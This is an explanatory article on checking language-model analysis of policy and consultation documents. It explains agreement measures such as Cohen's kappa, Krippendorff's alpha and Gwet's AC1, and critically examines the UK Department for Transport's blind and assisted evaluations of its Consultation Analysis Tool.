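# How experts check AI-assisted analysis of policy and standards documents

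## What reviewers check and how agreement is measured

Organisations now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for much of the first reading of long official documents. Government departments use them to sort the public's answers to consultations, researchers to classify laws, and standards bodies to compare standards. Cost is a large part of the reason. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that there are around 55 public consultations a year, some with hundreds of thousands of responses, and that turning the free-text answers into structured data by hand typically takes over half of a consultation's budget.

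Models make mistakes, so the same bodies ask experts to check the output. They then publish a figure for how well the model and the experts agreed, such as 92% agreement or a kappa of 0.56. Both figures can describe the same set of answers. To interpret either one, it helps to know what the experts looked at and which formula produced the number.

Suppose a ministry wants a list of the duties that a regulation places on firms. The regulation has 1,000 numbered clauses, including those in its annexes. A model processes the text and lists each duty it identifies with a clause number and a short description, such as "clause 14: the operator must keep incident records for five years". Each entry is a finding, meaning one checkable statement that a model makes about a document. A lawyer at the ministry then checks the list.

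### Errors in the list, errors in the check

The model may report an unsupported finding, which is a duty that no clause contains, such as a duty to notify the regulator within 72 hours. It may find the right clause but misread it, for example by dropping clause 14's exemption for firms with fewer than ten staff, or by reporting "must keep" where the clause has "may keep". It may leave out a duty, and these omissions are most likely when the duty is in an annex or a definition. It may also cite a source that doesn't exist, such as clause 1,043 of a regulation that has 1,000 clauses, or a guidance note that nobody issued.

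These errors take the lawyer very different amounts of work to catch. An invented clause number takes seconds, and an unsupported finding takes one look at the clause the model cites. A misread clause takes longer because the lawyer has to read it together with its exceptions and definitions. An omission isn't on the list, so the lawyer can find it only by reading the regulation.

Good recent evidence on how often models err in this kind of work comes from scientific manuscripts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of the criticisms, and three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) wrote the rest. The scientists judged the main point correct in 82% to 86% of the models' criticisms, depending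 on the model, compared with 92% for the referee they rated best on each paper and 79% for the one they rated worst. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well evidenced, compared with 48% for the best-rated referee.

Most of the models' wrong criticisms came from a weak grasp of a subfield's conventions, losing track of content across long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. Models would probably also lose track of content in a regulation with annexes. The three models also omitted points that the human referees raised. Together they commented on the same parts of a paper as the referees in 83% of cases, but made the same criticism in only 46%. Part of that shortfall arose because Kim and colleagues capped each model at five criticisms per paper, while the human referees averaged nearly nine.

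The lawyer can make mistakes too. Attention drops somewhere after the hundredth entry, so a wrong finding near the end of the list is more likely to get through than the same finding near the top. Lawyers also interpret the same text differently. One may hold that a duty to "be able to demonstrate compliance" is in effect a duty to keep records, while a colleague may not. The Department for Transport's analysts concluded from their own work that experts legitimately disagree about texts, and that this often makes a perfect score against human labels unachievable.

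Seeing the model's answer first can also bias a lawyer's own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Experimenters have measured this effect by showing a model's suggestions to some reviewers and hiding them from others. A lawyer who works down the model's list also checks only the entries on it, so she may strike out every bad entry and still give the minister a list with a third of the duties missing.

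Scoring uses the expert's judgement, called a reference label, as the answer key. When the expert overlooks a duty that the model found, the score counts the model's finding as an error.

### Where an expert can enter

Experts can first contribute before the model starts, when someone has to decide what counts as a duty and what kinds of duty there are. The Department for Transport's review of earlier work describes several ways of dividing the task between people and algorithms. Elisabeth Kirsten and colleagues had researchers write the full list of categories and left only the labelling to the models. The UK health department had an algorithm group the responses to a consultation on smoking and vaping, and its officials then read representative quotations and wrote a label for each group. Mistakes at this stage carry through to the final labels. When John Francis and colleagues let a model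 draw up its own themes before assigning them to responses, the final labels matched the human ones poorly, because the model could not assign a theme it had missed.

In the usual form of assisted review, an expert sees the model's findings, checks each one, and accepts or changes it. Some reports call this "non-blind" review. It catches unsupported findings and invented sources well but does little to catch omissions.

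When there is too much text to check in full, the expert can check a random sample. Reviewers at the Department for Transport read a random sample of consultation responses alongside the model's list of themes, and could reword, merge, delete or add themes. This took them between one and five hours per 100 responses. A formal check of which theme the model had assigned to each response was optional. The department argued that people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the exact percentage behind a theme matters less than whether the theme is on the list. That is reasonable for consultations, but it would be a poor rule for the list of duties, where a firm can be fined over a single clause that the model misplaced.

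The expert can also review blind, labeling the text without seeing the model's answer. Blind review is the most expensive method, because the expert redoes the whole task on as much of the text as the budget allows. It gives the least biased count of the model's omissions, because the expert's labels don't depend on the model's.

Finally, experts can settle disputes. Two lawyers label the same clauses separately and a third resolves any differences, or a larger group takes a majority vote. Some teams let several models vote instead. If the journal study is a guide, these votes are weaker evidence than they seem, because models that notice the same things plausibly also miss the same things. In that study, different models raised the same criticism of a paper in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for pairs of human referees.

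### One table and the measures taken from it

The lawyer can also work blind, without seeing the model's answers. She and the model separately record whether each of the 1,000 clauses sets a record-keeping duty. Their answers sort the clauses into four cells, one for each combination of yes and no.

| | Lawyer: duty | Lawyer: no duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: duty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Model: no duty | 40 | 860 | 900 |
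| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of judgements on which the two raters give the same answer. Here it is (60 + 860) / 1,000, or 92%.

Precision is the share of the model's findings that the reference labels confirm: 60 of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the findings in the reference labels that the model also made, again 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, on a scale from 0 to 1. Written out in cell counts, it is twice the number of shared findings divided by all the findings of both raters:

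F1 = (2 × 60) / (2 × 60 + 40 + 40) = 0.60

The 860 clauses that neither rater marked do not enter this formula anywhere. In percent agreement they supply 860 of the 920 matches.

In the table's example, a lawyer who reads only the 100 entries on the model's list can work out precision but not recall, because the 40 missed duties are among the 900 clauses the model left off. Reading a random sample of those 900 helps, but the sample has to be large. A sample of 50 would contain about two missed duties on average, and roughly one such sample in ten would contain none, which would leave the lawyer with the impression that the list was complete.

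Percent agreement has another weakness, which statisticians noticed long before language models: two raters will agree some of the time by luck. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement one would expect by chance. Cohen worked out pₑ from how often each rater uses each label. In the example both mark 10% of the clauses. Two raters who marked 10% at random, without reading anything, would both mark a clause 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and both pass over it 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 0.56. Perfect agreement gives 1. As Martin Bland explains in *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a kappa of 0 means that the raters' answers have no relationship, and a negative value means an inverse one.

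Some questions have ordered answers, and there plain kappa is too blunt. If a lawyer rates a clause "fully compliant", a model that answers "partly compliant" has come closer than one that answers "not compliant", but plain kappa counts both as simple misses. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the answers:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

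Suppose two raters each place 90 clauses evenly on those three levels, 30 to a level, and disagree on 18. Plain kappa is 0.70 no matter how far apart the ratings are. If one-step disagreements have a weight of one half and two-step disagreements a weight of 1, weighted kappa is about 0.78 when all 18 are one step apart and 0.55 when all 18 are two steps apart. Analysts choose the weights, and some square the distance, so a report that uses weighted kappa has to give the weights. With only two possible answers, as in the table of duties, weighted kappa is the same as plain kappa.

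Kappa in its basic form also needs exactly two raters, both of whom have rated everything. Krippendorff's alpha has no such limits. Klaus Krippendorff's own guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), covers any number of raters, missing ratings, and ordered or numerical scales as well as plain categories. The formula starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, 0.08 in the example. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both raters' pooled labels differ. The pool has 2,000 labels, 200 "duty" and 1,800 "no duty", so Dₑ is 2 × 200 × 1,800 / (2,000 × 1,999), or about 0.18. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.56. This is about the same as kappa because the model and the lawyer marked the same number of clauses. When one rater marks more clauses than the other, alpha is a little lower than kappa. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori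 (2024) built a web calculator that computes alpha.

Kilem Gwet, a statistician, thinks that kappa and its relatives get chance wrong. His argument in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* is that multiplying the two raters' frequencies gives a probability of agreement only if the ratings are independent, and two competent people reading the same clause do not produce independent ratings. Agreement by luck, in his account, requires that at least one of them is guessing, and nobody guesses on every clause. His own coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa and replaces the chance term with

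pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of items that the two raters put in the category. With π at 0.10, pₑ is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.90.

### Why rare labels pull the measures apart

The four scores from this one table (0.92, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.90) differ so much because record-keeping duties are rare. Kappa's chance term is 0.82 here and AC1's is 0.18. The two add up to 1 because AC1 in effect subtracts the rate at which the two raters would *disagree* if they labelled at random. As a label gets rarer, random agreement rises towards 100% and random disagreement falls towards zero, so for the same percent agreement kappa goes down and AC1 goes up.

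The first column of the next table repeats the original case. In the second column, duties are common. Each rater marks 500 clauses, and they still disagree on 80. In the third column, the lawyer marks 100 clauses and the model marks none.

| | Rare duty | Common duty | Model marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both / model only / lawyer only / neither | 60 / 40 / 40 / 860 | 460 / 40 / 40 / 460 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 900 |
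| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| F1 score | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

When duties are common, the three chance-corrected measures coincide, so the choice of coefficient hardly matters. The same is true in Gwet's textbook example, where two raters split 100 cases fairly evenly between two categories and agree on 75, and kappa, alpha and AC1 all fall between 0.50 and 0.51.

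In the third column, a model that returns an empty list finds none of the duties, yet its AC1 is 0.89. AC1 is useful for measuring how consistently two raters treat the whole body of clauses, nearly all of which are irrelevant. For a ministry that wants to find the duties, the F1 score and kappa are more useful, and precision and recall are more useful still because they separate false alarms from misses.

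Analysts at the Department for Transport object that kappa gives raters lower scores when one answer dominates, and that the formula wrongly assumes professionals guess at random. Following the methodologist Mary McHugh, they recommend reporting percent agreement alongside kappa. When nearly all the answers are the same, kappa can be close to zero or undefined. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters) was 0.027. On five others, all the raters gave the same answer every time. Expected agreement was therefore also 100%, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

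Statisticians know the combination of high agreement and low kappa as the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 as a way round it. Kim and colleagues took the same course in the journal study, and their figures are a good place to see what the choice brings out and what it hides. For 27 of the 82 papers a second scientist rated the same criticisms independently, 908 in all. These are their results on whether a criticism was correct:

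| Criticisms written by | Number | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Models | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| All | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |

For the human referees' criticisms, kappa is close to zero, while AC1 is high enough that most journals would accept it without comment. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the paradox and treat AC1 as their main measure. Their explanation is right about the arithmetic, because the scientists accepted the great majority of criticisms and rarely chose "not correct". On the three-level rating of significance, where the answers were more spread out, kappa and AC1 are much closer, at 0.31 and 0.44.

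Approximate cell counts, calculated from the percentages, make the low kappa harder to dismiss. Of the 568 human criticisms, both scientists rejected about 11, and only one scientist rejected about 87. So when one scientist called a referee's point wrong, the other agreed about one time in five. Of the models' criticisms, both rejected about 25 and only one rejected about 42, so the second scientist agreed a little over half the time. Percent agreement and AC1 barely reflect this difference, but kappa rises from 0.12 for the human criticisms to 0.47 for the models'.

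It is not clear why the scientists agreed more about the models' mistakes; perhaps more of these were plain factual errors. The instructions may have added to the disagreement, since the scientists had to mark a criticism as incorrect at "any slight doubt" and had no training session to settle how much doubt that meant. A single expert's "not correct" was weak evidence that a referee's point was wrong, so anyone using such labels to score a model would need a second opinion, above all on the rejected items.

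Figures of this kind give the human baseline, which is how well experts agree with each other on the same items. A model's agreement with an expert should be judged against that baseline, and statistical tests of whether a model can replace a rater build on the same comparison. According to the Department for Transport's summary of the study by Kirsten and colleagues, kappa between human researchers ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, and was lower for more complex material and longer lists of categories. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on the simpler tasks and 0.56 on the more complex ones. The lower score is much closer to the lowest human value than to the highest.

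A model's agreement with itself can't replace that comparison, because a model can repeat a misreading as consistently as a correct reading. In a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues, which the department also cites, pairs of trained annotators gave the same label about 79% of the time and pairs of crowd workers about 56%. Two runs of ChatGPT, on a setting that limits variation in its answers, matched about 97% of the time.

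### "Moderate", "weak" and "almost perfect"

Reports usually describe a kappa value with a word such as "substantial", most often taken from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). The Department for Transport credits the same scale to Cohen's 1960 paper, which is a common mistake. McHugh later proposed a stricter scale with clinical laboratories in mind, where she thought it misleading to call a value of 0.61 "substantial".

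| Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|
| 0 or below: poor | |
| 0.00–0.20: slight | 0.20 or below: none |
| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.21–0.39: minimal |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.40–0.59: weak |
| 0.61–0.80: substantial | 0.60–0.79: moderate |
| 0.81–1.00: almost perfect | 0.80–0.90: strong |
| | Above 0.90: almost perfect |

The agreement score of 0.56 between the model and the lawyer is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "weak" on McHugh's, as set out in *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either label. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cut-off points were arbitrary and offered them as a rough guide for practitioners.

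The usual thresholds for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. Data with an alpha of 0.80 or above are considered reliable, and data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. An alpha of 0.56 falls below both thresholds, even though a kappa of 0.56 computed from the same table is rated "moderate". The alpha thresholds are also conventions, but they are stricter and come from a field where the labels are often the only data a researcher has.

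The Landis and Koch labels cause more problems when they are applied to coefficients other than kappa. Kim and colleagues apply them to AC1 and describe their scientists' agreement on correctness as "almost perfect", while the kappa for the same ratings is "fair". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that the bands are inappropriate for AC1 because kappa and AC1 are not comparable. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, shows a smaller discrepancy in psychiatry. One pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for the same diagnoses.

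Sampling error makes it even harder to assign a kappa value to one band. A common approximation to the standard error of kappa is the square root of pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n, divided by 1 − pₑ. For the 1,000 clauses, this gives a standard error of about 0.048 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.65, which spans both "moderate" and "substantial". The calculation also assumes that the clauses are independent, which is rarely true of clauses in the same regulation.

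In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland says that how large kappa should be depends on how people will use the assessment. The table of duties supports this. A ministry that only wants to know how many record-keeping duties the regulation contains could use the model's total, since the model and the lawyer both count 100. But a firm that has to comply would be working from a model list with 40 duties missing and 40 that the lawyer does not recognise.

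## The UK transport department's tool, scored by blind and by assisted review

The Department for Transport used both blind and assisted review to score its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), a joint project with the Alan Turing Institute that sorts free-text consultation responses into themes. Agreement between the tool's labels and human labels, measured by kappa, was 0.71 under blind review and 0.91 under assisted review. The department introduced the results on 23 December 2025 on a web page titled *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, which gives the overall finding that the tool "accurately analyses free-text consultation responses". How far the results support that finding depends on why the two kappas differ.

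### How the tool sorts responses

The tool runs on Google's Gemini models. Officials supply the background to a consultation, the wording of each question and all the answers. The model then processes the same answers in several independent passes, which the department calls "analysts", and each pass generates themes. Each pass shuffles the answers and takes them in batches, because the position of an answer in a long text can affect how a model processes it. The passes produce many near-duplicate themes, so further model calls merge similar ones and write a title and description for each theme that remains. The tool also lists "golden insights", which are points that only a few respondents make but that may matter for policy.

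Experts then read a random sample of the responses and revise the list, justifying each final theme with a comment. They can trace every theme back to the passes it came from, and they told the department they valued this.

In the last step, theme mapping, several models label each response with themes from the revised list, and a theme counts only if a majority of the models assign it. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency used the tool on a consultation about who may book driving tests, and its *Improving car driving test booking rules* (2025) prints some of the comments. One respondent wrote that a proposal "would make the system fairer". This fits the theme "Creates a fairer and more equitable system", so the tool should give the comment a 1 for that theme and a 0 for most or all of the other 17. Counting the 1s for each theme gives the estimated share of comments that mention it.

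### Scores against labels made without the tool

The blind evaluation covered 11 questions and about 9,100 responses. Three of the questions came from a call for ideas on integrated transport, and researchers at the department labelled 200 responses to each. The other eight came from the Turing Institute, which paid crowd workers to answer them. Three trained crowd workers then labelled each of those answers, and the reference label was whatever at least two of them chose.

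Human analysts had found 165 themes in these responses. The tool found 124 of them, a recall of 0.75, with a range of 0.57 to 0.85 across questions. Precision was 0.50, so half of the tool's themes matched nothing on the analysts' lists. The department says an unmatched theme may be one the analysts missed, one they thought too minor to list, or one the model invented. It did not count how many fell into each group, so the number of invented themes is unknown.

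A language model also identified which themes matched. Its matches had an F1 score of 0.8 against human judgements, so some of the apparent misses and surplus themes are probably matching errors.

The department had also tried versions of the tool that grouped responses with older clustering algorithms. One of them scored an F1 of 0.77 for theme lists, according to the department's annex, against 0.59 for the tool in the blind evaluation. The department does not say which responses it tested that version on, so the two scores may not be comparable. It chose to use only language models because recall was more consistent and new features were easier to add.

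In the mapping test, the tool used the human theme lists, so mistakes in the first step did not affect the result. Precision was 0.71 and recall was 0.90, meaning the tool assigned most of the themes that people had assigned, but also many that they had not. The F1 score was 0.75, rather than the 0.79 that the usual formula would give from those figures, because the department calculates F1 for each response and then takes the average. Scores for individual questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

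For three of the crowd-sourced questions, the department knew enough about the respondents to test whether the tool mapped some groups' answers to themes less accurately. It regressed the F1 scores of 3,612 responses on the writers' age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. Together these explained almost none of the variation in the scores. The only statistically significant differences, of 0.03 each, favoured respondents from Asian and mixed backgrounds over white respondents. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly states that the tool was systematically less accurate for specific groups. The test could still have missed bias, because its respondents came from an online platform that requires reasonable English and because it covered only the mapping. A model could also overlook a group's concerns when it draws up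 the themes.

### Scores after experts corrected the tool

The assisted evaluation of theme lists covered 32 questions and 198,000 responses from four live exercises. A theme counted as correct if reviewers left it unchanged, as a false finding if they removed or substantially reworded it, and as an omission if they added it. The department counted a theme as a false finding even when reviewers gave it a new title but left its description unchanged.

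Even so, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.90. In the driving-test consultation, recall was 1.00, which under these rules means the reviewers added no themes to any of the six lists. Either the lists were complete or the reviewers didn't notice what was missing, and an assisted score can't show which. Recall was also 1.00 for a call for evidence on net zero ports, which is more convincing because there were only about 34 responses per question and the team read them all.

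To check how the tool mapped responses to themes, social researchers reviewed a random sample of 720 responses to seven questions and changed any label they disagreed with. They changed few labels, but found that the tool sometimes "read too much between the lines", assigning a related theme without direct evidence, and occasionally got the sentiment of a response wrong.

| | Blind | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
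| **Theme lists** | 11 questions | 32 questions |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| **Mapping** | 11 questions, 9,098 responses | 7 questions, 720 responses |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Percent agreement | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

In a post promoting the project, Google reports "up to 90% accuracy (various measures used)" and does not mention the two kinds of review. The table has two values of 0.90, one for theme recall under assisted review and one for mapping recall under blind review. Both measure recall, so neither means that nine in ten of the tool's answers are right.

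### Why the scores differ

Anchoring would produce a gap in this direction, and the department acknowledges the risk. But the two evaluations also used different questions, and six of the seven in the assisted mapping test came from the driving-test consultation. In the blind mapping test the tool applied themes that people had written, while in the assisted test it applied its own themes after experts had revised them, which is probably easier. The department also upgraded the models between pilots.

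The gap between blind and assisted scores shrinks when the reviews being compared are more alike. On the three questions that department researchers labelled blind, the tool's kappa was 0.83, 0.90 and 0.60, an average of 0.78. Leaving out the crowd workers cuts the difference in kappa from 0.20 to 0.13. The blind and assisted tests of theme lists both included the call for ideas on integrated transport. Recall there averaged 0.75 on three questions under blind review and 0.84 on 19 questions under assisted review, so the difference is 0.09 instead of 0.15.

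The researchers' own labelling shows a similar contrast with no model involved. For one question, INTS_Q48, two researchers labelled 50 responses separately and agreed on 97% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. For the other two questions, to save time, each researcher labelled one alone and then reviewed the other's labels for 10% of responses. The agreement score was 0.99, but the department does not specify whether that is kappa or percent agreement. If it is kappa, it is 0.22 higher than when they worked separately. If it is percent agreement, disagreements fell from 3% of labels to 1%. These reviews covered only about 20 responses per question, but they suggest that people accept a colleague's labels even when they would sometimes have chosen different ones themselves.

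Two questions show the difference between blind and assisted review most clearly. INTS_Q48 was part of the blind evaluation, and UKR_Q1, from an English translation of a transport survey of Kharkiv residents, was part of the assisted one. The department had two people label a sample of 50 responses to each question, which gives a human baseline.

| | INTS_Q48 (blind) | UKR_Q1 (assisted) |
|---|---|---|
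| Kappa, two humans | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Kappa, tool and human | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Percent agreement, two humans | 97% | 91% |
| Percent agreement, tool and human | 89% | 98% |

The human kappas are almost the same. The tool was 0.17 below the baseline under blind review and 0.17 above it under assisted review.

The tool's quality alone is unlikely to explain a score of 0.92. When two experts reach only 0.75, many of the labels depend on personal interpretation. To reach 0.92 with one of those experts working independently, the tool would have had to reproduce that expert's interpretations, including those the other expert did not share. A reviewer who starts from the tool's labels can adopt its interpretations instead. This isn't necessarily anchoring in the strict sense, because a reviewer told to change only the labels she disagrees with will also keep any she finds defensible.

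The size of the effect is unknown. Each baseline is based on 50 responses, and the two questions have different subjects and theme lists. The two researchers on INTS_Q48 had also written their list of codes together and discussed new ones, so they shared an understanding that the tool lacked. To measure the effect cleanly, a study would need to use the same responses, theme list and researchers, and hide the tool's labels for a random half of the responses.

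### Scoring against a vote and against single people

The Department for Transport also reports an overall kappa of 0.56 for the tool, well below the 0.71 from the blind evaluation. The 0.56 measures agreement with individual annotators on ten questions, including UKR_Q1. The 0.71 covers the 11 blind questions, eight of which use the crowd workers' majority vote as the reference label.

A majority vote raises kappa because it removes many of the individual annotators' errors. Suppose a theme is present in 20% of responses, and three annotators and the tool each mislabel 10% of responses at random. Any two of the four then agree on 82% of responses, with a kappa of 0.53. The annotators' vote is wrong only when at least two of them mislabel the same response, which happens 2.8% of the time. The tool agrees with this vote on 88% of responses, with a kappa of 0.66.

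The tool in this example makes exactly as many mistakes as a human annotator. Its score of 0.66 is fair against a better set of reference labels, but comparing it with the 0.53 for pairs of humans would make the tool look better than a human.

Voting probably doesn't explain all of the difference in the real figures. On one of the crowd-sourced questions, the tool's kappa is 0.53 against single annotators and 0.83 against the vote, but percent agreement rises only from 94% to 96%. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 0.87 against single annotators and 0.76 against the vote. A vote among the same three people could not change the label frequencies that much, so the department may also have averaged the kappas differently or used different theme lists.

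The tool's scores against single annotators are the right ones to compare with agreement between humans, and they include the best blind evidence in its favour. On all eight crowd-sourced questions, kappa is 0.02 to 0.05 higher between the tool and an annotator than between two annotators. That baseline is low, however, since pairs of crowd workers reached only 0.34 to 0.54. On the one blind question where two of the department's own researchers supplied a baseline, the tool fell clearly short of it, although the department concludes that the tool performs comparably to human experts.

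### How many responses a reviewer should read

Because the tool missed a quarter of the themes in the blind evaluation, the quality of the final list depends heavily on the experts who revise it. The department wanted them to read enough responses to be about 95% confident of seeing every main theme. It simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of responses and themes, fitted a regression to the results and used it to build a calculator. In the department's example, the calculator gives a sample of 120 for a consultation with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of responses. Reviewers who are still finding new themes after reading the sample should keep reading.

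Simple probability gives nearly the same answer. A theme in 5% of responses is absent from any one response with probability 0.95, so the chance that a random sample of 120 contains no trace of it is

0.95¹²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

The chance of missing at least one of the 15 themes is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 15 × 0.0021, or about 3%. It is lower if some themes are more common than 5%. The department counts a simulated review as having "perfect recall" when it finds at least 95% of the themes, so a review with 20 or more themes can miss one and still pass.

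The rule assumes that a reader recognises each theme the first time it appears. A theme in 5% of responses appears about six times in a sample of 120, and the rule counts it as found if it appears once. But a reader may mistake a single remark about, say, instructors' data protection duties for an aside or an example of a theme already on the list. If a reader has only an even chance of noticing a theme each time it appears, the chance of missing a given theme rises to 0.975¹²⁰, or about 5%. The chance of missing at least one of 15 such themes is then about one in two, if they occur independently.

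The tool's list offsets part of this. With a recall of 0.75, the tool would already have found about 11 of the 15 themes, leaving the reader to notice only the other four. Under the same even odds, the chance of missing at least one of those four is about 18%. The department is therefore optimistic in saying that human review brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. Neither evaluation measured that chance, because the blind one scored the tool's list before any review and the assisted one treated the reviewed list as the truth.

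The 5% threshold also matters because an important theme can fall well below it. In the driving-test consultation, harm to intensive driving courses accounted for 0.3% of the comments on the proposal to let only learners book tests, or about 110 of 36,938. Yet when Oreschnick (2025) explained the decision to instructors on the agency's behalf in *Changes to booking system*, he singled out businesses that offer intensive courses as particularly affected. Experts reading a random sample of 120 comments would have about a 70% chance of seeing none on this theme, so the consultation depends on the tool to find a point this rare.

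### Errors that probabilities and intervals leave out

The department hoped to use the models' own probabilities to find doubtful answers. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each one. When the model answers "True" or "False" to whether a response mentions a theme, the department might have a person check a label with a probability of 0.6 but not one with 0.99.

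In the department's tests, the models assigned probabilities close to 1 to every answer, including those that human reviewers judged wrong. The department says this is because the probability measures how likely the model is to produce a particular word after a given prompt, not how likely the classification is to be right. It suggests using disagreement among the voting models as a warning sign instead, but has not yet tested this, and it would miss errors that the models share.

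The tool gives users a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share of the responses. It draws 1,000 samples from the labelled responses, with replacement, recalculates the share for each sample and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This bootstrap method shows how much the share would vary if a different but comparable set of people had responded. It assumes every label is correct, so if the model wrongly assigns a theme to hundreds of responses, the same mistakes will appear in all 1,000 samples.

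The intervals become narrow when there are many responses. In the 36,938 comments on learner-only booking, the most common theme is preventing extra costs and unfair practices, at 41.1%, with a sampling uncertainty of about half a percentage point either way.

Mapping errors could change the figure much more. The ratio of recall to precision is the number of labels the tool assigns for each label in the reference. In the blind evaluation it was 0.90 / 0.71, or about 1.27. If the tool over-assigned this theme to the same degree, the true share would be about 32%. With the assisted evaluation's figures, 0.93 and 0.96, it would be about 42%. These estimates are rough, because the department averages precision and recall over responses, and the values for a single theme may differ. Still, they are ten percentage points apart, while the sampling interval is only about one point wide. Statistical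 methods exist for correcting such totals with a small set of expert labels, but the tool does not use these methods.

### Should the mapping check be optional?

The department leaves the mapping check optional partly because respondents are self-selected and partly because, it argues, a view that few people hold may still be important. Its internal guidance therefore prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. The department adds that human coders make errors too, that the tool's mapping scores are strong, and that users can see from the confidence intervals how uncertain the shares are. It would rather have experts spend their time on the themes and on the final report, for which they reread responses to choose quotations.

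The driving-test case supports the argument about importance. On test swaps and changes of location, 46.0% of respondents wanted to keep the current rules and 42.4% supported a limit of two changes, but ministers chose the limit. According to Oreschnick, the agency considered people's reasons as well as the numbers.

The agency still used the numbers to justify its choice, pointing out that the groups most affected preferred the limit. Among learners, 44.6% supported the limit and 41.6% supported the current rules; among instructors, the figures were 50.8% and 48.4%. Those percentages came from multiple-choice questions, whose answers need no interpretation. If officials argued the same way from theme shares, a difference of two or three points would be well within the range of the tool's errors.

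Published reports also sometimes give more precise figures than broad proportions. DVSA printed every theme's share to one decimal place, without the intervals the tool had supplied. It called the shares estimates and warned readers not to treat the consultation as a "vote". But its table ranks three themes at 41.1%, 39.6% and 38.4%, and a reader will naturally take the first to be the most common.

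The agency carried out the optional check and reports that the tool and a human analyst agreed on 98.61% of labels. For the comments about learner-only booking, the published shares imply an average of about 2.4 of the 18 themes per comment, so a tool that assigned no themes would have agreed with the published labels about 87% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative here. The agency's report omits it, but the department's evaluation gives 0.91 for the same consultation. The analyst could see the tool's labels, so both the 98.61% and the 0.91 are assisted scores.

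The high average scores are a weak reason to skip the check on a new question, because the tool's blind kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.90 across questions and its output didn't show which ones it had handled badly. The intervals don't show this either, because they leave out mapping errors.

The Department for Transport's *Better Connected* (2026) summarises 6,340 responses to the call for ideas on integrated transport. Its executive summary follows the guidance by listing the "top themes" for each question without percentages. People reviewed a sample of responses to each question, but the department calculated no agreement scores for the tool's mapping of responses to themes in the live exercise. Choosing the top three themes still depends on the tool ranking them correctly. In the blind evaluation, the rank correlation between the tool's order and the researchers' order was 0.98 on two questions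 from this call for ideas and 0.51 on INTS_Q48. The department attributes the low value to the very similar counts of two-thirds of the themes on that question. When counts are that close, a few mapping errors can change which themes reach the top three.

A blind check can be small. The department's researchers separately labelled 50 responses to INTS_Q48 to set their own baseline. Labelling 50 responses to each new question in the same way would probably reveal a mapping as weak as the tool's was on INTS_Q48.

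## The Consult tool, scored by what reviewers left unchanged

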